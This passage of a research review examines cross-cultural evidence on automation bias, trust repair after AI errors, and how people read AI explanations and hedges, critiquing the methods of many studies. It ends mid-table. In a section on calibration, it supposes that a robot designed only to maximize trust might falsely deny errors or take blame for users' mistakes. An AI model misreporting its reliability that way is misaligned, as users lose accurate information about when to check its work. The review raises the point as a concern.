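For example, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These falls were 60 and 37 points, compared with 14 points in Pakistan.

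The two studies differ too much to show that Pakistani doctors are harder to mislead. The mammography figures cover only the cases with wrong suggestions, while the Pakistani average includes three cases with good advice. The radiologists had to choose a single category, but the Pakistani doctors could earn credit for sound reasoning even if they chose the wrong disease. The radiologists had also seen ten correct suggestions in a row before the first error, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Because experience made such a difference among the radiologists, two groups of doctors could also respond differently just because one was more senior.

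*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who used conventional resources. The trial measures the effect of access and does not estimate the harm from planted errors.

A fair comparison would give the same cases and the same errors to doctors of similar seniority in both countries. It would also need more than 44 doctors in each country, because the difference between two trials as precise as the Pakistani one would have a margin of error of 9 to 12 points.

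### From test cases to clinics

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for automation bias during real consultations, where doctors don't usually receive advice that has been deliberately falsified in half of the cases. The researchers trained a program to distinguish notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by those who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. The two sets of notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans.

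The researchers call this "compelling evidence" that physicians did not simply adopt what the chatbot wrote, but it is weaker evidence that they checked the chatbot's assessments. If the chatbot usually reached the same conclusion the physician would have reached alone, the notes would look much the same whether she examined its assessment carefully or accepted it at a glance. Automation bias matters when the chatbot is wrong, and a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few such cases.

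In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a study based on Chinese material about rare diseases, 42 orthopedic physicians from one country diagnosed 40 cases, first without AI and then with it on the same day. This design can't fully separate the effect of the AI from that of a second look. The physicians' seniority made no significant difference to how much they improved (p = 0.10), but the researchers warn that the sample was too small to conclude that senior and less senior physicians benefit equally. They also warn that the results may not apply in other countries.

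### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested members of the public instead of professionals. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The samples represent all adults in seven of these countries, but only urban adults in China and Russia.

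Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with partly or completely hidden features. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained, or as still in testing and training.

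Horowitz and Kahn wanted to know how people's background in AI affects their response. They measured familiarity (for example, whether people had heard about AI from friends or in the news), knowledge (two quiz questions) and experience (coding or using AI applications), and combined the three into an index. This is how likely people were to switch answers after a recommendation from the AI:

| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
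|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The combined index peaks near the average participant's score. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know a lot recognize its limits.

The fall at high index scores is less certain than the rise at low scores, because the estimate for the highest scores depends on very few people. The index reached 0.86 in the data, but about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly.

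Switching can also be reasonable. The main analysis counts a switch the same way whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so a higher rate could reflect more over-reliance, less under-reliance or both. Participants had good reason to accept help, because even in the untimed practice rounds they averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing.

The switching rates may also make people seem more resistant to the advice than they were. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so about half should have contradicted the participants' first answers. People switched in 23% of the rounds with advice, which means they accepted roughly 46% of the recommendations they disagreed with.

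A smaller analysis, which includes only switches that corrected an error or introduced one, comes closer to measuring calibration. Among people who had done badly in practice, corrections made up about 50% of those switches for participants with the least background in AI and nearly 70% for those with the most. So knowledge of AI may help people choose which advice to accept, as well as affecting how much they accept.

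### What the nine countries can and cannot show

Despite its size, the experiment provides little evidence about differences between countries. Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model uses fixed effects, which give each country its own baseline, so a country where people switch more often doesn't distort the fitted curve. But the model fits the same curve shape to every country, and the paper gives no separate results for each one.

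If switching rose and fell steeply with knowledge in France but hardly changed in Japan, the pooled curve would fall between the two and describe neither country well. A thousand people per country, each completing ten rounds, is probably enough data to detect a difference that large. Researchers would need to let the curve vary by country and test whether it does.

Horowitz and Kahn selected countries with a national AI strategy, investment in AI, a prominent role in international security and a population that pollsters could sample reliably. Their sample included no low-income countries and none in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or South-East Asia.

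Using the curve to predict what will happen in those places assumes that knowledge of AI has the same effect in Malawi as in Sweden, and that differences between people show how one person would change as they learned more. Under those assumptions, if most people in a country know very little about AI, they would start at the left of the curve, slightly averse to it, and rely on it more as they learned the basics. But the experiment did not teach anyone about AI, and people who know more about it may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work through a task.

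### Equal averages in India and the United States

Two countries may have the same average aversion to algorithms for different reasons. Liu, Kirshner and Lim (2023) found that Indians and Americans were equally averse overall, but that how unique people felt and how familiar they were with algorithms mattered differently in the two countries.

These characteristics could plausibly affect aversion. Someone who thinks her tastes or symptoms are unusual may doubt that a system based on other people's data can handle them. Familiarity could reduce or increase aversion, since a regular user has seen more of an algorithm's successes and failures.

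The following imaginary figures show how such differences can disappear in an average. They give the share of good algorithmic advice that people reject in two countries where half the population is familiar with algorithms:

| | Unfamiliar people | Familiar people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Country B | 40% | 40% | 40% |

If familiarity itself reduces aversion in country A, a free trial could help there but would do nothing in country B. A company that looked only at the averages would expect the same approach to work in both countries. The averages would also diverge as people gained experience. If everyone in both countries became familiar with algorithms, rejection would fall to 30% in country A and stay at 40% in country B.

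Conversely, countries can have different averages even though people everywhere respond for the same reasons. Dong, Conway and colleagues, in *Fears about Artificial Intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application*, argue that this is true of people's fears about AI in different occupations. Individuals are more afraid when AI seems to lack the traits they think a job requires, and this relationship also predicts how the pattern of fears varies between countries. If people in one country think compassion matters more in a judge than people in another country do, they may be more afraid of AI judges even though the psychology is the same.

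The two findings don't contradict each other, because aversion to an algorithm's advice and fear of AI in an occupation are different things.

According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), people are most averse to algorithms when the alternative is an expert or someone close to them. A patient in Mumbai might prefer an algorithm to a stranger but not to the doctor who has treated her family for years. If an experiment offers "a human" as the alternative in two countries, participants in each could therefore be imagining a different kind of person.

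### Human and AI experts in the OECD and India

In *From OECD to India*, Agrawal, Kandul and colleagues (2023) measured behaviour as well as trust. They recruited 351 people from OECD countries, mostly rich democracies, on Prolific and 302 people in India on MTurk. Nearly three-quarters of the OECD responses came from Europe and most of the rest from North America.

Participants played the operator of a drone system on either rescue or terror-defence missions. They made eight decisions, half with a human expert and half with an AI, and had 30 seconds for each. Some received advice before choosing, while others could overrule a choice the expert had already made. The researchers changed the characters' names and appearance to suit each sample.

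Each decision had three options. In a rescue, for example, one option might offer the best chance of saving somebody, and another the highest expected number of lives saved. The expert recommended each of these two kinds half the time, and never recommended an option that was poor on both counts.

In both samples, people followed the AI about as often as they followed the human. The estimated differences were no more than one percentage point, with a margin of error of about four points. Neither sample showed a general aversion to algorithms or a general preference for them.

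The design makes it hard to conclude more than that. Someone who ignored the expert and always chose the option with the best chance of success would still match half of the recommendations, and participants' actual rates of agreement were often close to half. On a first terror-defence mission with an AI, OECD participants went against its recommendation 49% of the time and Indians 46%. OECD participants followed the experts more often on later missions, but Indians hardly changed. Participants may have given equal weight to human and AI advice, or little weight to either.

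The experiment also cannot measure over-reliance, because none of the recommendations was clearly wrong. Indians and Europeans could follow reasonable advice equally often and still respond very differently to an obvious error.

The questionnaires, unlike the behaviour, did show differences between the samples. Agrawal and colleagues asked separately about trust in an expert's ability and about moral trust, which covers sincerity and ethics. Their statistical model gives these averages:

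| | AI expert | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in ability, India | 5.22 | 5.46 |
| Trust in ability, OECD | 5.66 | 5.14 |
| Moral trust, India | 4.99 | 5.64 |
| Moral trust, OECD | 4.35 | 4.98 |

Indians rated the human expert above the AI on both ability and morality. OECD participants considered the AI more capable but the human more moral. Indians would therefore appear more averse to AI than Europeans and North Americans in a survey about ability alone, but more trusting of it in a survey about morality alone. Neither difference led people to follow one kind of expert more than the other.

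These differences may come entirely from the makeup of the samples rather than from country. The Indian participants were about ten years older on average (35 against 25), and only 24% were women, compared with 58% in the OECD sample. About 81% of the Indians had studied mathematics, compared with 36% of the OECD participants. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* cites a study in which being male, young and highly educated was strongly associated with positive attitudes to AI, while national culture played a secondary role.

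The differences in trust remained when Agrawal and colleagues adjusted for these characteristics and several others. But no adjustment can separate country from platform, because all the Indians came from MTurk and everyone else came from Prolific. American MTurk workers might have answered more like the Indians than like Prolific workers in Germany. A sample of Americans from MTurk, or of Indians from Prolific, would have helped distinguish the effect of country from that of platform.

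The two samples differed most on who is responsible for the outcome. On a seven-point scale, Indian participants rated the AI's responsibility at about 4.5 and OECD participants at 2.6. Indian participants also held programmers and sellers more responsible. A habit of choosing high numbers probably doesn't explain this, because the two samples rated their own responsibility about equally, and Indian participants rated the AI's ability lower.

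Agrawal and colleagues suggest that Indians spread responsibility more widely because their culture is more collectivist. They did not measure how collectivist their participants were, so this remains untested. They could have asked each person about it and checked whether the more collectivist participants in both samples held the AI more responsible.

### Acceptance without evidence

Other research in India describes much more deference to AI than the drone experiment found. In a study of 32 interviews and 459 survey responses, 79.2% of respondents indicated that they accepted AI decisions. The researchers concluded that people in India give AI a kind of authority, regarding its influence over their actions as legitimate without adequate evidence of what it can do.

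They identified four attitudes that make users vulnerable: faith in the system, forgiveness when it fails, self-blame and gratitude. Self-blame is perhaps the most important for calibration. If a loan app rejects a man by mistake and he concludes that he filled in the form badly, he has no reason to trust the app less, and the next mistake will surprise him just as much. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made students warier of a bad advisor, but such feedback might have less effect on people who blame themselves for an AI's errors.

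Interviews are a good way to discover such attitudes because people can give reasons that a researcher might not have anticipated. The survey adds evidence that acceptance is common among its respondents. But neither measures how often Indians follow wrong advice. People may say that they accept AI decisions because they imagine the decisions being right, or because objecting to an app would achieve nothing. Even accurately reported attitudes may predict behaviour poorly, since earlier experiments found weak to moderate correlations between trust questionnaires and reliance.

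The study also has no American or European figure to compare with the 79.2%. If 75% of Germans would have given the same answers, high acceptance of AI would not be specific to India.

Some international surveys find more positive attitudes in Asia or in emerging economies. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that people in Asian countries are more likely to think AI benefits society. Agrawal and colleagues cite a study in which Indians rated a humanoid robot called Pepper higher than Americans and Germans did for empathy, trust, reliability and expertise. The participants had only seen a picture of the robot.

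Such differences may have causes other than culture. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025) found that differences in democracy partly account for the greater acceptance of AI in emerging countries. Their results held when they adjusted for AI literacy and a measure of national individualism. Political institutions could affect how much people expect from a new technology, or how freely they criticize it in a survey. But countries that differ in democracy also differ in many other ways, and researchers can't randomly assign political systems, so the cause is hard to establish.

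### Agreement, conflict and gaps

The experiments in India don't support the idea that Indians are generally more or less averse to AI than Westerners. Liu, Kirshner and Lim found equal aversion, and Agrawal and colleagues found that both of their samples treated human and AI advice alike. In both the Pakistani trial and the mammography experiment, medical training didn't fully protect people from bad advice.

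The clearest conflict is between findings from India. The interviews and survey portray people who accept AI almost on faith, while Agrawal and colleagues found that Indians trusted human experts more. Both could be true, because a person can accept an AI's decision and still think a human would have made a better one. The participants and settings also differed. MTurk workers who have studied mathematics may be less impressed by AI than Indians in general, and a loan app feels different from a fictional drone. An experiment could test this by giving Indians from both backgrounds the same wrong advice, once from an AI and once from a human.

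To find out whether over-reliance is more common in one country than another, researchers need participants from both, advice that is sometimes wrong, and a separate count of how often people follow the wrong advice. None of these studies has all three. The Pakistani trial included wrong advice but covered only one country. Horowitz and Kahn included wrong advice and participants from nine countries but combined the countries in their analysis. Agrawal and colleagues compared two populations but gave them no clearly bad advice.

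These behavioural experiments also leave out the people whose behaviour is hardest to predict. Their participants were doctors, online workers and adults polling firms could reach, with nobody from sub-Saharan Africa and hardly anyone from Latin America. A first-time user in rural Mozambique, asking a chatbot in her second or third language about a sick child, might be more cautious than any of them or far more trusting. The curve from the nine-country experiment suggests caution, but the interviews in India suggest trust.

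## Trust repair after AI errors, compared across countries

When a person notices that an AI has made a mistake, the system's next message can affect whether she keeps using it. If the system apologizes, it can blame itself or its circumstances. For example, a delivery robot that brings the wrong parcel could say "Sorry, I misread the label" or "Sorry, the label was smudged."

Culture might affect trust repair because people learn from those around them what a proper apology contains. Attributing an AI's error to a smudged label may sound like an excuse where people expect whoever made a mistake to accept the blame, but like useful information where people usually explain mistakes by the situation. The same explanation could then restore trust in one country and lower it in another.

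Most predictions about robot apologies come from research on people. *Sorry, It Was My Fault* (Zhang, 2021) describes experiments in which participants played a manager hiring a tax accountant and watched a video of a candidate who had shown a lack of either skill or honesty. Apologizing restored more trust than denial after a lapse of skill, but less after a lapse of honesty. The proposed reason is that people treat a single dishonest act as a reliable sign of character, so admitting one damages trust, while they may dismiss a single poor performance as a bad day. After a lapse of skill, candidates also regained more trust by blaming themselves than by blaming their circumstances. Most robot errors look like lapses of skill, so a robot should apologize and accept the blame.

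### An American baseline

Researchers at the University of Michigan recruited 400 people in the United States through MTurk to test several ways a robot could respond to its errors. Each participant worked in a virtual warehouse with a robot that fetched ten boxes. The participant compared the serial number on each box with the one on a monitor, and earned a point for approving a correct box or rejecting a wrong one. The robot brought the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth tries.

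After each error, the robot apologized, denied the mistake, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated their trust before and after each error. A fifth group had a robot that made no errors. Each group had 80 people.

Apologies and denials worked better among participants who thought the robot could have experiences such as joy, fear or pain. This belief had no clear relationship with how well promises worked. Beliefs about the robot's ability to plan and pursue goals made no detectable difference to how well any of the robot's responses worked.

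This moderator could produce differences between countries if people in some attribute feelings to robots more readily than people in others. The sample was also unusually attentive, since the researchers replaced 296 people who failed attention checks.

Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *Having The Right Attitude*, counted three studies in which a robot's apology repaired trust and three in which it did not. Because findings on apologies are already mixed, different results from a Korean and an American experiment would be weak evidence that the countries differ.

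### The same robot in two countries

Zhang and Lee (2025), in *But You Shouldn't Blame Me*, compared 330 participants in the United States, who provided 743 observations, with 368 in South Korea, who provided 1,027. They tested three kinds of failure:

- In a logic failure, the robot understands the request but gets part of the answer wrong.
- In a semantic failure, it gives an irrelevant or meaningless answer.
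- In a syntax failure, it does not carry out the request at all.

The robot followed each failure with a self-blaming apology, an apology that blamed circumstances, a denial or no repair.

The American figures match those in Zhang's thesis, which describes the American half of the study in detail. The participants were undergraduates in communication courses at one university, with an average age of 20. Of the 291 who gave complete responses, 245 were American, so "US participants" describes where they studied better than their nationality. They watched videos of NAO, a small humanoid robot, answering questions about a patient's prescription, and imagined that they were the person talking to it. Each student saw three of 13 versions, one of which contained no failure.

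All three kinds of failure had a more negative effect on Koreans than on Americans, which Zhang and Lee had not expected. Koreans also judged the causes less charitably. The four responses, however, had broadly similar results in both countries. This last finding is less vulnerable to differences in translation or rating habits because it rests on comparisons within each country.

The main exception came after syntax failures. Among Koreans, a self-blaming apology restored significantly more trust than a denial, which Zhang and Lee consider consistent with Korean norms. The thesis reports the same comparison for the American students. The figures below show how much higher trust was after a self-blaming apology than after a denial, with 95% confidence intervals:

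| Failure | Trust in the robot's competence (11-point scale) | Trust in its integrity (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.81 (0.16 to 1.46) | 0.60 (0.21 to 0.99) |
| Semantic | 0.51 (−0.18 to 1.20) | 0.46 (0.13 to 0.79) |
| Syntax | −0.02 (−0.64 to 0.61) | 0.36 (−0.01 to 0.72) |

These effects range from about zero to 0.57 standard deviations. Neither result for syntax failures is statistically significant, but a significant result in Korea and a nonsignificant one in the United States do not by themselves show that the countries differ. The American estimate for integrity only just misses significance. The thesis also reports inconsistent results for competence after syntax failures, with group averages half a point apart (7.56 and 7.04) but practically no difference in the statistical test. If the averages are right, American students responded to syntax failures much as they did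 to semantic ones.

The samples were too small to settle whether Americans and Koreans respond differently to an apology. If the observations were spread evenly over 13 versions in both countries, each version had about 57 in the United States and 79 in Korea. If they were also independent, the study could reliably detect a national difference in the effect of an apology after one kind of failure only if the difference was at least about 0.7 standard deviations, which is larger than any effect in the table. Combining all three failures lowers that threshold to about 0.4. The similar results are therefore good evidence against a very large difference, but the study could have missed a difference even if Koreans responded to an apology half or twice as strongly as Americans.

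### What the apology achieved

A self-blaming apology can beat a denial because the apology helps or because the denial hurts. Averages for the American students across all three failures suggest that it was mostly the second:

| Robot's response | Trust in competence (11-point scale) | Trust in integrity (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-blaming apology | 7.69 | 4.71 |
| Apology blaming circumstances | 7.60 | 4.53 |
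| No repair | 7.56 | 4.64 |
| Denial | 7.27 | 4.25 |

These averages come from separate analyses, so the smallest differences between them mean little. Trust was about the same after either apology as after silence. Denial lowered trust in the robot's integrity by 0.39 points compared with silence (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.60), or nearly 0.4 standard deviations. *Sorry, it was my fault* (2023), the journal version of the thesis, also concludes that denial is more harmful than no attempt at repair. Students thought the robot that failed was less competent than the one in the failure-free video, whatever it did after the failure.

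Several predictions from research on human apologies failed:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| A self-blaming apology restores more trust than one that blames circumstances | No significant difference among Americans: 0.10 points for competence (−0.27 to 0.46) and 0.18 for integrity (−0.03 to 0.39) |
| An apology makes the cause of the failure seem more temporary | No detectable effect among Americans |
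| A denial makes people look for a cause outside the robot | No detectable effect among Americans |
| Blaming circumstances works better on Koreans than on Americans | Not supported |

The second and third predictions concern how repair should work. Attribution theory, which deals with how people explain events, holds that a robot regains trust by changing what people believe caused the failure. Students who thought the cause was temporary trusted the robot more, and this belief accounted for about 8% of the variation in trust. But the robot's words did not noticeably change the belief. Zhang suggests that words may be too weak to change it without better performance, or that the study was too small to detect a slight effect.

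Zhang also suggests that blaming circumstances did no clear harm because people attribute less moral agency to a robot than to a colleague, and so may be less inclined to think it is lying when it makes excuses. The same could be true in Korea, which would help explain why a difference in norms about human apologies did not produce the expected difference with robots. Zhang and Lee asked participants about the causes of the robot's failures, but to test the explanation from norms, researchers would also have to ask what a person ought to say after a mistake.

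### Korean experiments with investment advice

Two experiments from Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea tested apologies by an AI that gives investment advice. In both, participants made 40 choices in a stock-market game, and the AI apologized after its advice had damaged their trust.

*How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?* (2021) assigned 193 people to a humanlike or machinelike AI that blamed either itself or outside causes. The humanlike AI regained more trust when it blamed itself, while the machinelike AI regained more when it blamed outside causes.

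*I Believe AI Can Learn from the Error. Or Can It Not?* (2023), a study of 150 people, compared the belief that AI can improve with the belief that its abilities are fixed. Trust fell less when people believed AI can improve, and also when the AI blamed outside causes for its error. Trust recovered most when people believed the AI's abilities were fixed and the AI blamed outside causes. This makes sense, because an AI that can't improve and admits to poor judgment will presumably misjudge the market again, while outside causes may not recur.

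It is tempting to set these results beside the American ones. NAO looks human, and American students hardly cared whether it blamed itself or its circumstances. The participants in the first stock-market experiment did care, and preferred a humanlike AI to blame itself. But the experiments differ in too many other ways:

| | American students and NAO | Korean stock-market experiments |
|---|---|---|
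| Participant's role | Watched videos and imagined taking part | Made 40 investment choices |
| AI's job | Answer questions about a prescription | Recommend investments |
| Evidence of failure | The person in the video already had the right information | Advice turned out badly |
| Outside cause | Hard to believe | Easy to believe, since markets are unpredictable |

The last difference could explain much of the result by itself. An adviser can plausibly blame the market for a loss, but few outside causes could excuse a robot's misreading of a prescription. The preference for outside causes is not limited to investing. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen on navigation with a robot, in which blaming external factors repaired trust best and admitting a lack of integrity repaired it worst.

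The Korean groups were also small, with about 48 people each in the first experiment and 38 in the second. With 48 people per group, an experiment can reliably detect this kind of reversal only if the effect of the AI blaming itself differs by about 0.8 standard deviations between humanlike and machinelike AI. The reversal may be real but smaller than it appeared. An American team could learn more by repeating the game with the same AI and the same losses than by running another study with a different robot.

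### Apologies from chatbots

Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, showed 162 Prolific workers conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. The chatbot recommended nursing or teaching to her because she was a girl, invented a research article, or gave the wrong time for a reservation. Participants then chose between apologies presented in pairs. Some were a bare "I'm sorry", some expressed sympathy, and others explained how the error had happened.

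Participants generally preferred explanations, but they favoured sympathy after the biased career advice and had no clear preference after the invented article. They were choosing which of two apologies sounded better, and may have done so without trusting the chatbot any more than before. Every conversation also ended with the chatbot correcting its mistake and Alice satisfied, which is a better outcome than many users get.

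In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, Chen, Luo and Yin (2025) studied blame in online medical consultations. The team, based in Macau and mainland China, ran an experiment with 512 participants that varied whether the AI doctor blamed itself or outside causes, how much social support it offered and how human it seemed. A written consultation is easier to reproduce abroad than an encounter with a robot, so the same design could allow a cleaner comparison between countries if the apologies sound equally sincere in each language.

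The direct comparison between the United States and South Korea has so far covered only a small part of how trust repair might vary across countries. South Korea is educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, so the only WEIRD trait it lacks is being Western. It is also highly connected, and many Koreans have long used digital technology. An apology that repairs trust in both countries may still fail with people who have never used a chatbot.

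### When repair makes calibration worse

In the warehouse experiment, the robot was right seven times out of ten whether or not it apologized, so when an apology raised trust, the robot had not become more accurate. In its denials, the robot falsely claimed to have picked the correct box, yet these worked better on people who thought it had feelings.

A worker might respond to a robot's first error by checking half of all boxes at random. If the robot gets 30 boxes in 100 wrong, she will miss about 15 errors. If an apology reassures her and she checks only a fifth of the boxes, she will miss about 24, yet a trust questionnaire would show a successful repair. But if the robot were wrong only once in 1,000 boxes and she had begun checking every one, the same apology might save her a lot of unnecessary work.

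The same question applies to the Koreans' stronger reaction to failures. They may have judged the robot too harshly, or the Americans may have been too forgiving. Neither group knew how often the robot failed, so their reactions to a video of a single failure can't show which is true.

People seem to lower their trust when a promise turns out to be empty. In *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost significantly more trust than one that made a general apology. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites an experiment in which a broken promise was also worse for trust than no response. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports research in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three violations.

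Accepting blame, however, can win approval even when it is misleading. Van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf (2021) found that people rated a robot more positively when it blamed itself for a failure in joint work, apparently most of all when it was not at fault. A robot designed only to maximize trust might therefore take the blame for its user's mistakes, and the user would learn nothing about how reliable either of them is.

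An apology can help people calibrate their trust if it contains accurate information. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024), a review of research from 2020 to 2023, distinguishes this informative function from giving comfort and upholding standards of behaviour. A warehouse worker who hears "Sorry, I often misread handwritten labels" knows which boxes to check, whereas "I'm so sorry, I feel terrible" doesn't give them that information.

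People need different information after an AI makes an error. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology improved how people felt about the interaction more than it restored their belief in its abilities. Optimistic participants accepted a single error without asking for new evidence, while pessimistic ones cared more about seeing the robot correct it. Optimists are the most likely to need a reminder to check the AI's work, but a study that counts repair as a success whenever trust goes back up would barely detect that need. To compare how well people in different countries calibrate their trust, researchers would have to let the AI keep answering after its apology, sometimes correctly and sometimes not, and record which answers people accept.

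## Explanations and expressions of confidence across cultures and languages

An AI system can give reasons for an answer or indicate how sure it is, to help people judge the answer. This works only if people interpret the reasons and the wording as the designers intended, and their interpretations could vary with culture and language.

### Explaining a machine as one explains a person

Peters and Carman, whose audit found mostly Western samples in studies of explainable AI, carried it out to support a broader argument:

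1. Most AI explanations for non-experts cite factors inside the system, much as people explain one another by beliefs and desires.
2. People in many non-Western societies more often explain behaviour by roles, rules and circumstances.
3. People want explanations of an AI to resemble their explanations of people.
4. The usual AI explanations may therefore satisfy people in those societies less, and seem less trustworthy to them.

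When a nurse helps a patient in trouble, an internal explanation is that she wants to relieve his pain, and an external one is that looking after patients is her job. Peters and Carman wrote similar pairs for AI systems. In one, a learning app called Wiski recommends an exercise to a student, either because Wiski thinks the exercise matches her level (internal) or because it matched the level of most users like her (external).

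Their audit supports the claim that most explanations are internal. Of the 206 papers, 183 (88.8%) focused on internal explanations, and only seven considered explanations that cited things like social rules or contexts. But the 183 include papers on explanations that show how much each piece of information affected the output. If a bank's program lists the missed payments that led it to refuse a loan, the explanation reveals something about the program's workings, but it also cites the applicant's circumstances and doesn't attribute beliefs to the program. Explanations that resemble talk about a mind are therefore probably less common than the 88.8% figure suggests.

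Peters and Carman support the claim about non-Western societies with psychological studies in which participants from India, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and China explained behaviour by external factors more than Americans did. These are differences in tendency, and Peters and Carman warn against stereotyping. The studies recorded how people explain behaviour, which may differ from the explanations they want to receive. For example, a woman who blames traffic for a colleague's lateness may still want to know which part of an X-ray a program relied on.

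The weakest step, which the paper leaves largely implicit, is from people to machines. The paper itself cites an earlier study in which participants from WEIRD countries emphasized how humanlike a virtual agent was, while participants from elsewhere emphasized that it was artificial. If that is typical, people outside the West may be the least likely to apply their ideas about human behaviour to an AI.

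Peters and Carman acknowledge that they had no data on whether people from different cultures would react differently to their paired explanations. None of the 206 papers had tested this. A fair test would need better pairs, because the external version of the Wiski message adds evidence about other students, and people could prefer it for that evidence alone. A preference also would not show whether people's trust is well calibrated, since an explanation that people like can make them more willing to accept a wrong answer.

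*Preferences for AI Explanations Based on Cognitive Style and Socio-Cultural Factors* (2024) is the closest later test. It used four scenarios, including shopping and making pancakes. People with a holistic style of thinking, who pay more attention to context, tended to prefer explanations that cited the AI's goals, while analytic thinkers, who focus more on objects and rules, tended to prefer ones that cited its beliefs. Psychologists have found holistic thinking more often in East Asia, so preferences could well differ between regions. But goals and beliefs are both internal, so the study did not test the main contrast. Preferences also varied with gender, religious belief, education and political party, so people in the same area might want different explanations.

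In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) examined whether community health workers in India preferred and trusted a chatbot's advice more when it sounded like a peer, a story or an authority. The study included social context, but it varied how the advice was presented, not the reasons given for the AI's output. Because all participants were from one country, it also can't show a difference between cultures.

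### Health workers and a yellow doll

Community health workers in rural India are a useful group for testing AI explanations because they differ from the usual participants in schooling, language and experience with computers. Most are women from the communities they serve, with a few weeks of medical training. In *It cannot do all of my work*, Okolo, Kamath and colleagues (2021) interviewed 21 of them by telephone in 2020. Before the interview, each watched a short Hindi video in which a health worker used an AI app to diagnose a baby with pneumonia. The script mentioned that the app sometimes made mistakes.

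The workers knew very little about AI and often assumed that the app had more expertise than they did. But they also expected to notice its mistakes. Many said they would correct a mistake by running the app again until it gave the diagnosis they believed was right, which would give them no independent check on their own judgment.

For *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value*, Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) let workers try an app in person. They recruited 35 women in western Uttar Pradesh through a local organization. The women averaged 43 years of age and 14 years of experience, and 28 had at most a high-school education. None used a computer. Each woman photographed a baby doll that the researchers had coloured yellow. A mock app on a tablet diagnosed jaundice, then showed simplified versions of two common kinds of AI explanation, which mark the parts of a picture that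 contributed most to the diagnosis.

All 35 workers struggled with these explanations. Most thought the marked areas were the parts of the baby with jaundice, when they were the parts that had most influenced the app. Some read a row of pictures as the story of one baby getting sicker. Only one worker could use the colour scale. When the researchers added confidence percentages, one worker took "95" for the baby's temperature in Fahrenheit, then couldn't make sense of the other two figures, 3 and 2.

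The researchers kept revising the design. Colours caused trouble because the workers knew them from public health posters, where red means danger and green means safe. Replacing colours with outlines and labels helped a few of the workers.

Most of the workers already trusted the app highly, and the explanations increased that trust even though the workers misunderstood them. They compared the app to a thermometer or a blood pressure monitor, and one insisted that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation contradicted what they knew about jaundice, they tended to doubt themselves. They still wanted explanations, both to learn from them and to persuade parents to take a sick baby to a doctor.

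The thermometer comparison fits poorly with the argument about internal and external explanations, because people don't ask what a thermometer believes or what its social role is. In the earlier interviews, however, workers often assumed that AI worked like human intelligence. The same kind of user may therefore think of an AI as a mind or an instrument, depending on what she has seen it do.

*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a study of training for health workers in rural India, treats the earlier research as a sign that these workers may defer to AI even when it is wrong. The worry is reasonable, but neither of the earlier studies measured whether they do. The telephone interviews were about a video, and the mock app diagnosed jaundice in a plainly yellow doll, so no participant had an obviously wrong diagnosis to reject.

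The interviews also do not show that the confusion was specific to India, because they had no comparison group. Americans who had left school early might mistake a map of an AI's reasoning for a map of symptoms too. The findings are stronger evidence that a design can fail with novices than that it fails because of their culture.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Words may be easier to understand than percentages or coloured patches. A system can hedge by adding a phrase that expresses doubt. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedging on 404 MTurk workers in the United States.

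Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional search engine, which was right on exactly half of the questions. Half of the answers began with a hedge in two of these groups, either a first-person one such as "I'm not sure, but it seems" or an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems", depending on the group. The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was wrong.

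People who saw no hedges agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time and got 63.9% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 74.8% and accuracy rose to 72.8%, both statistically significant changes. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects (77.6% and 67.9%) that were not significant. The two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on either measure, so the experiment doesn't establish that the word "I" made people more careful, though the word did make them less keen to use the system.

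Separating right from wrong answers shows where the gain came from. These figures come from an exploratory analysis and give the share of questions that participants got right:

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
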